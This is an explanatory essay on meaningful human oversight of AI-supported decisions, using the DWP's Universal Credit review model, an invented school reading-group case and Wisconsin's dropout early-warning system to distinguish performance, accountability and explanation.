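# Meaningful human oversight of AI-supported decisions in mental health, education and government

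## What human oversight of an AI-supported decision involves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening in its outputs, rules or use to reduce harm. Clinics, schools and public agencies rely on this work when they use AI to flag, score, rank or advise on people. For example, a hospital team may receive a suicide-risk score for a patient, a school a list of pupils likely to drop out, and a benefits office a list of claims to check. A decision is AI-supported when a system's output selects, scores, recommends or drafts, regardless of who gives final approval. The organisation that uses the system on people (the deployer) often buys it from a separate provider, and usually promises that a human stays in charge. How much control that person has depends a great deal on where in the process they are involved.

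In November 2026, for example, the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model on Universal Credit, the means-tested payment for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps officials choose which claims go into Targeted Case Reviews, a programme of checks on claims already being paid. A spokesperson said DWP staff would always make the decision on a selected case.

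A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion of those referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains none of the rates. The two statements are compatible because the DWP holds that claim reviews are not fraud investigations. But a claimant under review still has to produce evidence of her circumstances, and the review can end in recovery of an overpayment and, in some cases, a penalty or prosecution, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* by the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity.

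Most reviews find no error in the claim. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, puts the share that identify a payment error at 21 per cent, IBTimes UK reports. The DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same proportion, with "incorrectness" found in 243,600 of 1,149,940 claims reviewed by the end of March 2025. Roughly 906,000 reviews found no error. Some of the 243,600 claimants benefited from the review because the department had underpaid them. The figures end well before the reported trial, so they can't show how accurate the new model is. A yield of one in five also doesn't prove that claims were badly selected. If only one claim in twenty contained an error (an invented figure), reviewers who picked claims at random would find errors about a quarter as often.

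### The chain of choices

People make every choice that leads to a review, most of them long before a reviewer opens a file.

The chain starts with a purpose. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes the reviews as a check that people receive the correct amount, whether they have been overpaid or underpaid. The department's headline measure counts only savings, meaning overpayments recovered plus the future overpayments that officials estimate they have prevented, so correcting an underpayment adds nothing to the total. The department aims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

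Someone then has to turn the purpose into a target, the measurable outcome that the model predicts. A model that predicts "any error" would select different people for review than one that predicts "a large overpayment". The department says that the model identifies claims that may need further review, which is consistent with either target.

Models of this kind learn from data on past cases, so earlier choices about which cases to check can affect which ones the models flag. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that previous DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants, and it has asked whether historical data could carry that bias into new tools.

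Somebody must also set the threshold, the score above which a claim goes to review. Staffing often determines it. The department aimed to have 5,930 full-time-equivalent reviewing agents by March 2025, and keeping that many people busy requires a long list of claims. A lower threshold normally brings more reviews and more errors found, but a smaller share of reviews that find one. The DWP's figures fit this pattern. Completed reviews rose from 24,180 in 2022–23 to 923,630 in 2024–25, while the share with an error fell from 32 to 20 per cent. But a change in the mix of claims, or thousands of inexperienced reviewers, could also have lowered the share. CPAG reports that the programme began with lower-risk claims from the pandemic period, which is hard to reconcile with the department simply working down its ranking.

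Selection turns the scores into a list of people. Before the current trial, according to *Targeted Case Reviews* (Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues, 2023), a risk-based system assessed all Universal Credit claims older than six months and suggested a sample for review. It is unclear whether an official now looks at each suggestion before the claimant hears about it, because the department describes the model only as an aid to prioritising.

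Someone also has to decide whether the reviewer sees a score, a reason for the flag, or only the fact that the claim is on the list. A reviewer who knows only that a claim is on the list may well assume that there is something to find.

At the human decision stage, the reviewer decides whether the claim is correct. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output, but a selection system proposes no outcome, so the nearest equivalent is closing the review with no change. By the department's own figures, reviewers did this in about four out of five cases, which suggests that they do not simply accept whatever the computer flags. Human judgment therefore appears to affect the outcome, but it comes too late to spare the claimant the review.

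Appeals have the same limitation. People can usually appeal only an outcome, such as a cut in payment, so a claimant whose review ends with no change has nothing to appeal.

The table marks where people usually sit along this chain, in systems of this general type, and where a deployer could add one.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Where another person could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ministers, senior managers | Representatives of affected people, before approval |
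| Target | Analysts, provider | The governing body, which approves the outcome to predict |
| Data | Analysts, provider | A caseworker who knows how the records came about |
| Threshold | Managers, often by staffing | The governing body, with estimates of the errors at each setting |
| Selection | Often nobody, case by case | An official who can strike a name off before first contact |
| Output shown | Software designers | Reviewers who try out the screen before launch |
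| Human decision | The reviewer | A second reviewer for a sample of cases |
| Appeal | A senior official or tribunal | Someone who can hear a complaint about selection itself |

In the table, "governing body" means the people who decide whether to use a system, for what purpose and under which rules. In a small school, this may be the head teacher alone.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation use three phrases for these positions, though their usage varies. Here, a human is *in the loop* when an output has no effect on a person until a reviewer has acted on that case. A human is *on the loop* when outputs take effect automatically while she watches and can stop or reverse them. A human is *over the loop* when she decides whether the system runs at all, for what purpose and within which limits, and judges it by its results across many cases.

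A school can have all three kinds of oversight at once. A teacher who must approve each AI-drafted grade before the pupil sees it is in the loop. When tutoring software moves pupils between levels automatically, a teacher who follows the moves on a dashboard and can undo them is on the loop. The governors who decide which year groups use the software and look at the results each term are over the loop.

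A deployer's true statement about human oversight of one choice can therefore give a false impression of another. A DWP decision-maker is in the loop for any change to a payment, but unless an official vets each name, people may be at most over the loop for selection.

### False alarms, missed cases and automation bias

In the benefit reviews, a false alarm is a correct claim that the system flags, and a missed case is an incorrect claim that it does not flag. The 21 per cent figure concerns only false alarms. To estimate missed cases, the department would have to review a random sample of the claims that the system did not flag and count the incorrect ones.

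Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. It matters for oversight because it makes the person responsible for catching the machine's errors less likely to catch them. Experiments have found it in trained professionals, including radiologists.

Automation bias is harder to establish outside the laboratory than people tend to assume. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of police in Durham, England. From 2017, officers used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. They kept the final say but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias.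 Frequent agreement alone does not show bias, because officers who checked every file carefully would also often agree with a tool that was often right. Stronger evidence would be officers following the tool in cases where it was wrong and the file showed the error.

A figure from the DWP has the same weakness. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about another model, which flags risky requests for benefit advances, the DWP reported that agents had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. Agents could have reached that number by checking each request carefully or by simply trusting the flag. To tell which, a reader would also need to know how many flagged requests agents approved and how many of the rejected requests were genuine.

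### Who bears the errors

Patients, pupils and claimants usually cannot ignore a bad recommendation the way a shopper can. Three features of their position make them vulnerable even if they are otherwise healthy, articulate and well informed.

A Universal Credit claimant depends on the benefits office and has no other to turn to. A patient in crisis or a pupil in a local school is in much the same position.

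They also know little about what the system has done. The EDPS observes that people may not be aware that automated decision-making affects them. The DWP says that some of its model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This reason is sound, since people could use a published list of warning signs to avoid them. But a claimant who does not know why the model picked her cannot point out that it relied on false information.

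Errors and delays can seriously harm the people these decisions affect. A late payment can mean missed rent, and a missed warning sign in a clinic can mean a death. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. They concluded that the claimants' accounts raise significant questions about fair process. Twenty-two interviews can show what kinds of harm occur, though not how common they are. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman alleges that the department reviewed her claim repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her allegation concerns the reviews and is not evidence about the model, but it does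 suggest how much a false alarm may harm a vulnerable person. The harm from delay is harder to gauge because the department did not record how long it took to contact claimants under review, according to CPAG, which cites a 2023 freedom of information response.

### What would make oversight meaningful or effective

Several bodies have tried to define what oversight requires beyond having a person in the process. For the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the minimum is that at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight is *meaningful* when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", rather than a formality or a symbolic gesture, and when the person has the power and the position to monitor in substance. It is *effective* when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", in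 particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS offers these as working definitions, separate from the legal duties of human involvement.

Meaningful oversight and effective oversight overlap, since both are meant to improve decisions. A practical way to distinguish them is by the evidence needed to assess each. An inspector can learn much about whether oversight is meaningful from the reviewer's working conditions, including how long she has per case, what information she can see and whether she may reject the system's recommendation. The inspector can establish whether oversight is effective only from its results, because a conscientious reviewer with enough time, information and authority may still miss the system's errors if nothing in the file reveals them.

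The EDPS paper also concentrates on real-time oversight, when someone can still intervene before an output takes effect. In the Universal Credit trial, the review itself is part of the effect, so a check that starts with the reviewer comes too late to prevent that part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, takes a broader view. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

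In the definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the work and train people for it. It is welcome when a caseworker happens to notice something odd, but that does not amount to oversight. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to take it. According to the preprint, oversight without that control creates an illusion, in which people carry responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. "Sufficiently" is the least precise term, because somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and to whom.

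Effective oversight can mean three things, in increasing order of difficulty. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. If a deployer says only that "a human reviews every case", it is unclear which of these it expects.

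Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time* oversight, people act on single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In *systemic* oversight, people monitor many cases together and change the system, the task or the organisation around it. In *compliance* oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts; their example is a hospital compliance officer who acts on patient reports and orders that a model be retrained.

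In the Universal Credit trial, the reviewer belongs to the real-time layer, as would an official who could remove a name from the list before the department contacted anyone. Neither could detect the skew that the Administrative Fairness Lab reports in earlier tools. A reviewer sees one claimant at a time, and each referral of a disabled claimant may look reasonable even if the total does not. The pattern appears only in aggregate. An analyst in the systemic layer can find it by comparing selection and error rates between groups, and can move the threshold or withdraw the model. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, has said that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, and that the trial runs under existing safeguards and equality standards. The people who enforce those standards, in the compliance layer, need the breakdown by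 protected characteristic that the MP requested in October 2026.

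## How performance, accountability and explanation differ

If the DWP published the error rates that the MP asked for, readers would learn how well its model selects claims, and for which groups. A claimant under review would still not know why the model picked her or who must answer for that choice. *Performance* is how often, and for whom, the system or a person using it gets the right result. *Accountability* exists when a named person or body must answer for the result to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences. An *explanation* is an account of why an output or decision came about, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. Organisations often supply one of these when asked for another, as when a parent asks why her child got no help and is told that the software is 90 per cent accurate.

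An invented case illustrates the differences. Nadia is nine and changed schools last year. Her new school belongs to a trust that buys a model from a provider. The model scores each pupil from 0 to 100 on their risk of falling behind in reading by the summer, and pupils who score 60 or more get a place in a small reading group. Nadia scores 22. The school's support coordinator may override any score but keeps this one, so Nadia gets no place. Her mother, who hears her read every evening, thinks this is a mistake.

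### Three kinds of performance

Suppose the provider reports that the model is right about 85 pupils in 100. This figure measures the performance of the model alone. If 15 pupils in 100 fall behind, a model that rated every pupil as low risk would also be right about 85 in 100, but it would miss every pupil who needed help.

The coordinator and the model together have a different accuracy from the model alone. If she overrides ten of the hundred scores, correcting four that were wrong and spoiling six that were right, the school ends up with correct scores for 83 pupils, two fewer than with the software alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The provider's accuracy figure doesn't include these errors because it describes the scores before the coordinator changes them.

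Neither figure shows whether the reading group helps any child read better. The group may not work, or it may take children out of lessons they need more. The effect on people's lives matters most and is the hardest to measure. If the group does work, many pupils with high scores will catch up, and by the summer the model will appear to have been wrong about them. The trust would learn more by comparing children who scored just under 60 with those who scored just over it, since they should differ in little except the help they got.

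### Three kinds of explanation

When Nadia's mother asks why, an analyst could tell her how the model computed the score, for instance that good attendance and a file without recorded concerns lowered it. The coordinator could explain why she let the score stand. The governors, who approved the scheme, could justify giving places to children at risk of falling behind and setting the threshold at 60.

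These accounts can go wrong in different ways. The analyst's is true if it matches what the software did, however foolish that was. The coordinator's is true only if it gives her actual reasons, which people don't always report reliably. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discussed this problem with people who build, buy and use AI systems. Its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) says some of them argued that humans tend to give self-serving explanations that misrepresent how a decision was made. The data scientists in the group wanted explanations that truthfully justify a decision rather than just list its causes. The governors' account could be criticised for giving only a cause. "We had money for thirty places" may be exactly why the threshold is 60, but it doesn't show whether thirty places are enough.

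The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* uses "explanation" more broadly. Its six types include a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, and a "responsibility explanation", which covers who developed and manages the system and whom to contact for a human review. Nadia's mother needs that contact, though it gives her no reason for the decision. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, adds that when a human was meaningfully involved, the affected person should learn how and why that human reached a judgment with the AI's help. By that standard, Nadia's mother needs more than a list of the model's inputs, because the coordinator made the final decision.

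### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is the vaguest of the three words in ordinary use. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the European Union, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In Nadia's case, the actor might be the head teacher and the forum a complaints panel of governors.

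If any of these elements is missing, the arrangement is something other than accountability. If the trust puts the model's documentation online but nobody in particular examines it, that is transparency. If it consults parents before it buys the model, that is participation, since accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at what the actor has done. If the head meets Nadia's mother only out of kindness, she has no obligation to do so and can stop. If the panel can question the head but its judgment cannot have consequences, she is only providing information. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though a forum need not impose any. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still good at getting people redress. Consequences also include a forum's power to block or amend a decision, which would probably help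 Nadia more than a reprimand for the head.

Explanation is one of the duties within accountability, and an actor can explain a decision without being accountable for it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece about American public agencies, disputes the common assumption that transparency, explanations and human review together largely solve the problem. Spatola writes that an official may stay responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine's output.

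The forum also matters, because different forums want different information and apply different standards. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political (elected representatives), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (client groups and charities). A school inspector might look at reading results across the whole trust, and a court might look at whether the school followed the law, but neither would necessarily ask whether Nadia can read. A parents' association might well ask, but Bovens doubts that such groups are full accountability forums, because they often have no power to judge or impose consequences.

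### Three versions of Nadia's case

Suppose the model is right, and Nadia would catch up by the summer without help. Her mother asks the coordinator to justify the decision. The coordinator refers her to the trust, the trust refers her to the provider, and the provider's staff point out that the school decides who gets a place. The prediction is accurate and the decision does Nadia no harm, but nobody is accountable for the decision. Her mother cannot find out whether it was right, and nobody is obliged to check that the model stays accurate. Models can become less accurate over time, for example when a school changes its reading test or starts to record concerns differently.

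In another version, the coordinator writes Nadia's mother a clear letter explaining that Nadia's score was low because she attends regularly, did as well as expected in her last test and has no reading difficulties on file. Every statement is true, but the decision is wrong because Nadia's old school never forwarded its notes about her difficulties. The letter is still useful because her mother can see what is missing, though a parent who didn't know about the notes would probably have found it convincing. Whether it helps Nadia depends on accountability. If someone has to consider her mother's reply and can reverse the decision, the explanation leads to a correction. Otherwise, her mother has a better understanding of the mistake but no way to get it corrected.

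The last version is harder to judge. The head appears before the governors' panel and accepts responsibility, and the panel can order a place for Nadia. But the model is so complex that nobody can say why Nadia scored 22. This can still be accountability by Bovens's definition, which requires an actor to explain her own conduct. The head can tell the panel why the school adopted the model, what evidence she had that it worked and why nobody sat down with Nadia and a book. The panel can judge all of that, but not whether there was a good reason for the score. If the head only accepts blame and cannot explain her own conduct either, the panel can punish her but has very little to judge or learn from.

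### Tracking and tracing

It is unfair to blame a head teacher for a system she never controlled. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to say what control would require. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners agreed on it without defining it in detail. The two philosophers argue that a human presence is not enough, since a person whose job is to push a button when a light goes on controls very little.

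In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails to respond to reasons, and the process behind a brainwashed person's actions is not her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by applying the same two requirements to people and machines working together. They call these requirements tracking and tracing, and both are necessary for control.

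*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system would do if those facts were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

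The school can run the same test on Nadia's score. The reading group exists because some children need help to read, so the score should track that need. Suppose an analyst adds the missing notes from her old school without changing her reading results, and the score jumps from 22 to 71. He then keeps the notes but enters much better reading results, and the score hardly moves. The model would then be tracking paperwork rather than need. It may still be right about most pupils, because most children who struggle have notes on file, so good accuracy figures do not show that it tracks need. The analyst can run this test without understanding the model's inner workings, as long as he can change the inputs.

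Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement, including the people in it. If the coordinator listens to new pupils read and overrides the scores that don't fit, the school as a whole responds to need even though the model does not. In this case she leaves Nadia's score unchanged without hearing her read, so the tracking condition fails, at least if need is the relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human but do not settle whose reasons count. A trust that mainly wanted to save money could have a system that tracked its reasons very well. The two philosophers accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, so the governors still have to justify the rule.

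*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be able to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others may legitimately blame her for its effects. In one military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

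Nadia's school could easily have the same gap. An analyst at the provider knows that scores for children who have changed schools are unreliable, but assumes schools will check them. The coordinator knows that parents will blame her for a bad decision, but believes the score reflects everything relevant about the child. Each has half of what tracing requires, and a conversation between them might close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

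Tracing and accountability do not guarantee each other. A coordinator who understands the model and her role satisfies tracing even if no forum ever questions her, while a panel can summon a head who understood neither the model nor their own role.

### What two citizens' juries chose

Whether people want an explanation may depend on what they have to give up for it. In February 2019, the ICO put this trade-off to two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question and deliberate on it. It commissioned the juries jointly with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester, as part of a project with the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions.

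van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the design. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 18 jurors for Manchester and 18 for Coventry, aiming to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and a national survey in its views on automation. Each jury sat for five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then chose between three imaginary systems in each of four settings. The 85 per cent system stood for roughly the accuracy of a human expert. The votes of both juries together were as follows.

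| Setting | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health settings, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer and thought an explanation could come later. Some also thought patients could do little with an explanation because they could not change the factors behind the decision. For job applicants and offenders, jurors valued explanations because people could use them to challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. The overall result for job applicants is less solid than it appears, because the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the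 middle one.

The health settings were the only ones where jurors asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision, and nearly all of them had chosen to forgo an explanation there. People seem able to accept not knowing how a machine reached a diagnosis while still wanting someone to be accountable for it.

The votes are weaker evidence about how much people value explanations. The ICO concedes that its questions may have encouraged jurors to think like the majority whom the system gets right. Some industry participants who discussed the findings doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed themselves. McGrath (2021) reanalysed the findings with additional measures in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* and argues that they might have been different. The witnesses also differed, as jurors heard from a patient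 waiting for a kidney but not from a job applicant or an offender.

None of the settings involved a school or a psychiatric clinic, and dividing health from everything else would be a poor guide to either. The ICO suggests that the difference may lie in features such as urgency, whether people can change the factors behind the decision, and whether the data come from a scientific or a social process. Nadia's case resembles the job application on those criteria, because it can wait a week and rests on records that teachers wrote and her mother could correct. A suicide-risk score can be as urgent as a stroke, but it may draw on clinicians' notes, which are much more open to interpretation than a brain scan. The juries' findings informed the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, joint guidance with the Turing Institute that is under review because of a data law passed in June 2025.

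### The case for putting performance first

The juries' invented figures show why someone might put performance first. Among 1,000 children, the system that is 95 per cent accurate gets 50 wrong, while the explainable one, at 75 per cent, gets 250 wrong. Choosing the explainable system means that 200 more children miss help they need or take a place they don't. Most parents would presumably accept a decision without reasons if the alternative was a wrong one. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it helps, although nobody fully understands how. Van der Veer and colleagues cautiously conclude that a blanket right to an explanation may not serve citizens' interests where it reduces accuracy.

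Explanations may help people find errors, but with these figures parents and teachers would have to find and correct 200 of the explainable system's 250 errors, or 80 per cent, to match the opaque system, even if none of the opaque system's 50 errors came to light. If the explainable system were 93 per cent accurate, they would need to correct only 20 of its 70 errors. Much therefore depends on the size of the gap in accuracy. The organisers chose the juries' figures to offer a clear choice, and van der Veer and colleagues note that relatively simple models sometimes do about as well as complex ones. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that many organisations keep investing in unexplainable systems because they assume these are intrinsically superior. A deployer should test that assumption on its own data before giving up explanations.

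A stronger reply is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons even when those reasons improve nothing. A patient can refuse lithium, but Nadia's mother never agreed to the model and can't opt out of its result. The school is using power over her child, and she is entitled to know on what grounds. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system, when it also matters whether the person being judged has the opportunity to understand and question the judgment. Most of the jurors wanted AI decisions explained wherever a human would usually explain them, and in much the same way. Parents expect a teacher to tell them why a child is not getting help, so the jurors' standard also supports giving Nadia's mother reasons.

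The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy competes with only one of the three kinds of explanation. If a model is very complex, it may be impossible to say how it computed Nadia's score, but the coordinator can still say why she relied on it, and the governors can still defend the threshold. Neither explanation requires a less accurate model. However, if the coordinator's only reason is that the score was low and the model is usually right, she has said nothing about Nadia in particular. The school can get a reason specific to Nadia without examining how the model works, for example by having a teacher listen to her read.

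## Deciding whether to use a system, and who has a say

The governors at Nadia's school can defend the threshold of 60 only if they could have chosen a different one. If the trust bought the model over the summer and the provider fixed the threshold, the governors are defending someone else's decision. A governing body directs a system when it can refuse the system, choose its aim, change its rules and stop it. Each of these powers requires different information, and an outsider can usually check whether the body has that information.

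| Power | What the body needs to know | Sign that the power is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the system | How well staff do the job now, and the evidence that the system would help | Managers signed the contract before the body discussed it |
| Choose its aim | What the model predicts, and what that leaves out | No member can say what a high score means |
| Change its rules | How many errors each threshold would cause, and for whom | Only the provider can move the threshold |
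| Stop it | Results in use, and how staff would manage without it | Nobody has named a result that would end its use |

A board that can reject any purchase but hears about the product only from its sellers has little basis for rejecting one. The power to stop using a system also tends to weaken as staff lose practice in doing the work themselves. Stopping may also come too late for some people. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, abandoned its grading algorithm in August 2020 only after pupils had received their results. The DWP's promise to consider alternatives to its Universal Credit model is hard to enforce unless the department says what results it expects.

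### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a human to check a doubtful system's outputs, as a condition of approving it, offers little protection. By "human oversight" he means only a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output. He is therefore criticizing reliance on reviewers, and governing bodies are part of his remedy.

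Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion lets staff override the algorithm, but most of the research he cites finds that people are bad at telling its good outputs from its bad ones. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Explanations and training, the usual ingredients of "meaningful" review, don't solve the problem either, since explanations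 can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations and automation bias persists after training.

Green argues that if reviewers do not provide the protection, policies that rely on them make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame to staff who have little control over those tools. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigating officers, although the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green adds that even a perfect reviewer could not fix a tool with an unjust purpose, and would make it harder to argue against using the tool at all.

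The evidence supports "cannot reliably" better than it supports "cannot". Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) support his position with a review of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. That benchmark is demanding, because a caseworker with a model may do worse than the model alone and still do better than she did without it. The review is good evidence against assuming that a human check adds safety, but it does not show that giving a caseworker a model makes her decisions worse.

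Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written justification, which must show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its use crosses no "red line", such as, in his view, police facial recognition. The algorithm should have a smaller role the more a decision depends on individual discretion and the weaker the evidence that the algorithm is accurate and fair. People should decide alone where discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If discretion matters little and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. If the agency plans to use human reviewers, it needs experimental evidence, ideally from lay people first and then from practitioners, that reviewers can do what it asks of them.

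In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the plan before the agency can go ahead. Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model. A 2018 ordinance there requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments publish a report on the proposed uses and impacts, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and can reject the proposal.

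### Does this hold new tools to an unfair standard?

A manager with a long waiting list might object that experiments and hearings delay a tool that could help, and that existing decisions never had to pass such a test. Green accepts that algorithms have made some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, which gives her objection some support. Where algorithms do better, leaving decisions to humans by default also harms people, though those people are much harder to identify than the victims of a faulty algorithm.

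Part of this objection does not apply to Green's proposal. He asks whether the tool would improve human decisions, so his benchmark is current practice, not perfection. He also reserves the procedure for high-stakes uses and points out that an agency that refuses a particular algorithm can still make other changes. It might hire more staff or use software for a different part of the job.

But the new tool still has to be justified, and the old practice doesn't. This is partly reasonable. A faulty model can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, whereas caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, and a system is hard to remove once an organisation has reorganised around it. These reasons are much weaker when current practice is known to be poor and the system's errors are mild and easy to reverse, as when it assigns pupils to reading groups. A short trial with a fixed end date would then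 be better than a year of hearings. In either case, the governing body should ask for the error rates of current decisions alongside those of the model, because without them neither the manager nor her critics can say how much harm a delay would do.

### Five questions, with Wisconsin as the example

Before it adopts a system, a governing body should ask what problem the system would solve, what the alternatives are, whether a prediction would change what anyone does, who could be harmed and who may say no. It should ask these questions in that order, because a poor answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

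Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a good test case because researchers had nearly a decade of its data. The state's education department launched it in 2012. The system uses more than 40 characteristics, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11 per cent get the high-risk label. School counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which pupils to help first as they enter high school.

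Dropout was a real problem in Wisconsin. About 90 per cent of the state's pupils graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94 per cent for White pupils and 75 per cent for Black pupils. Prediction can help schools identify which pupils are likely to drop out, but it can't by itself keep them in school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, conclude that not knowing who would drop out was not what held the state back. Five of its more than 500 high schools produced a tenth of all dropouts, and the state could identify those schools without machine learning.

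As an alternative, Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as school size and the area's median income. They compared it with one that also used facts about individual pupils, training both on about 160,000 pupils and testing them on another 40,000. Of the 11 per cent of pupils whom the individual model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent for the school-level model, so the individual model was somewhat better at finding future dropouts. They argue that this hardly matters for deciding whom to help, because a measure that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would do so in either group. That assumes the help works about equally well for both groups, which they cannot confirm from their data. The school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. The result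 depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, so they warn against applying it to places as different as New York City.

The hardest question is whether the predictions changed anything. They ranked pupils accurately by risk. Among roughly 215,000 pupils in four year groups, nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, against 83 per cent of those labelled moderate and under 70 per cent of those labelled high. But if a high-risk label leads to effective help, more of the pupils who receive it should graduate on time, which makes the prediction less accurate. In the same way, a high score would turn out to be wrong if Nadia's reading group worked.

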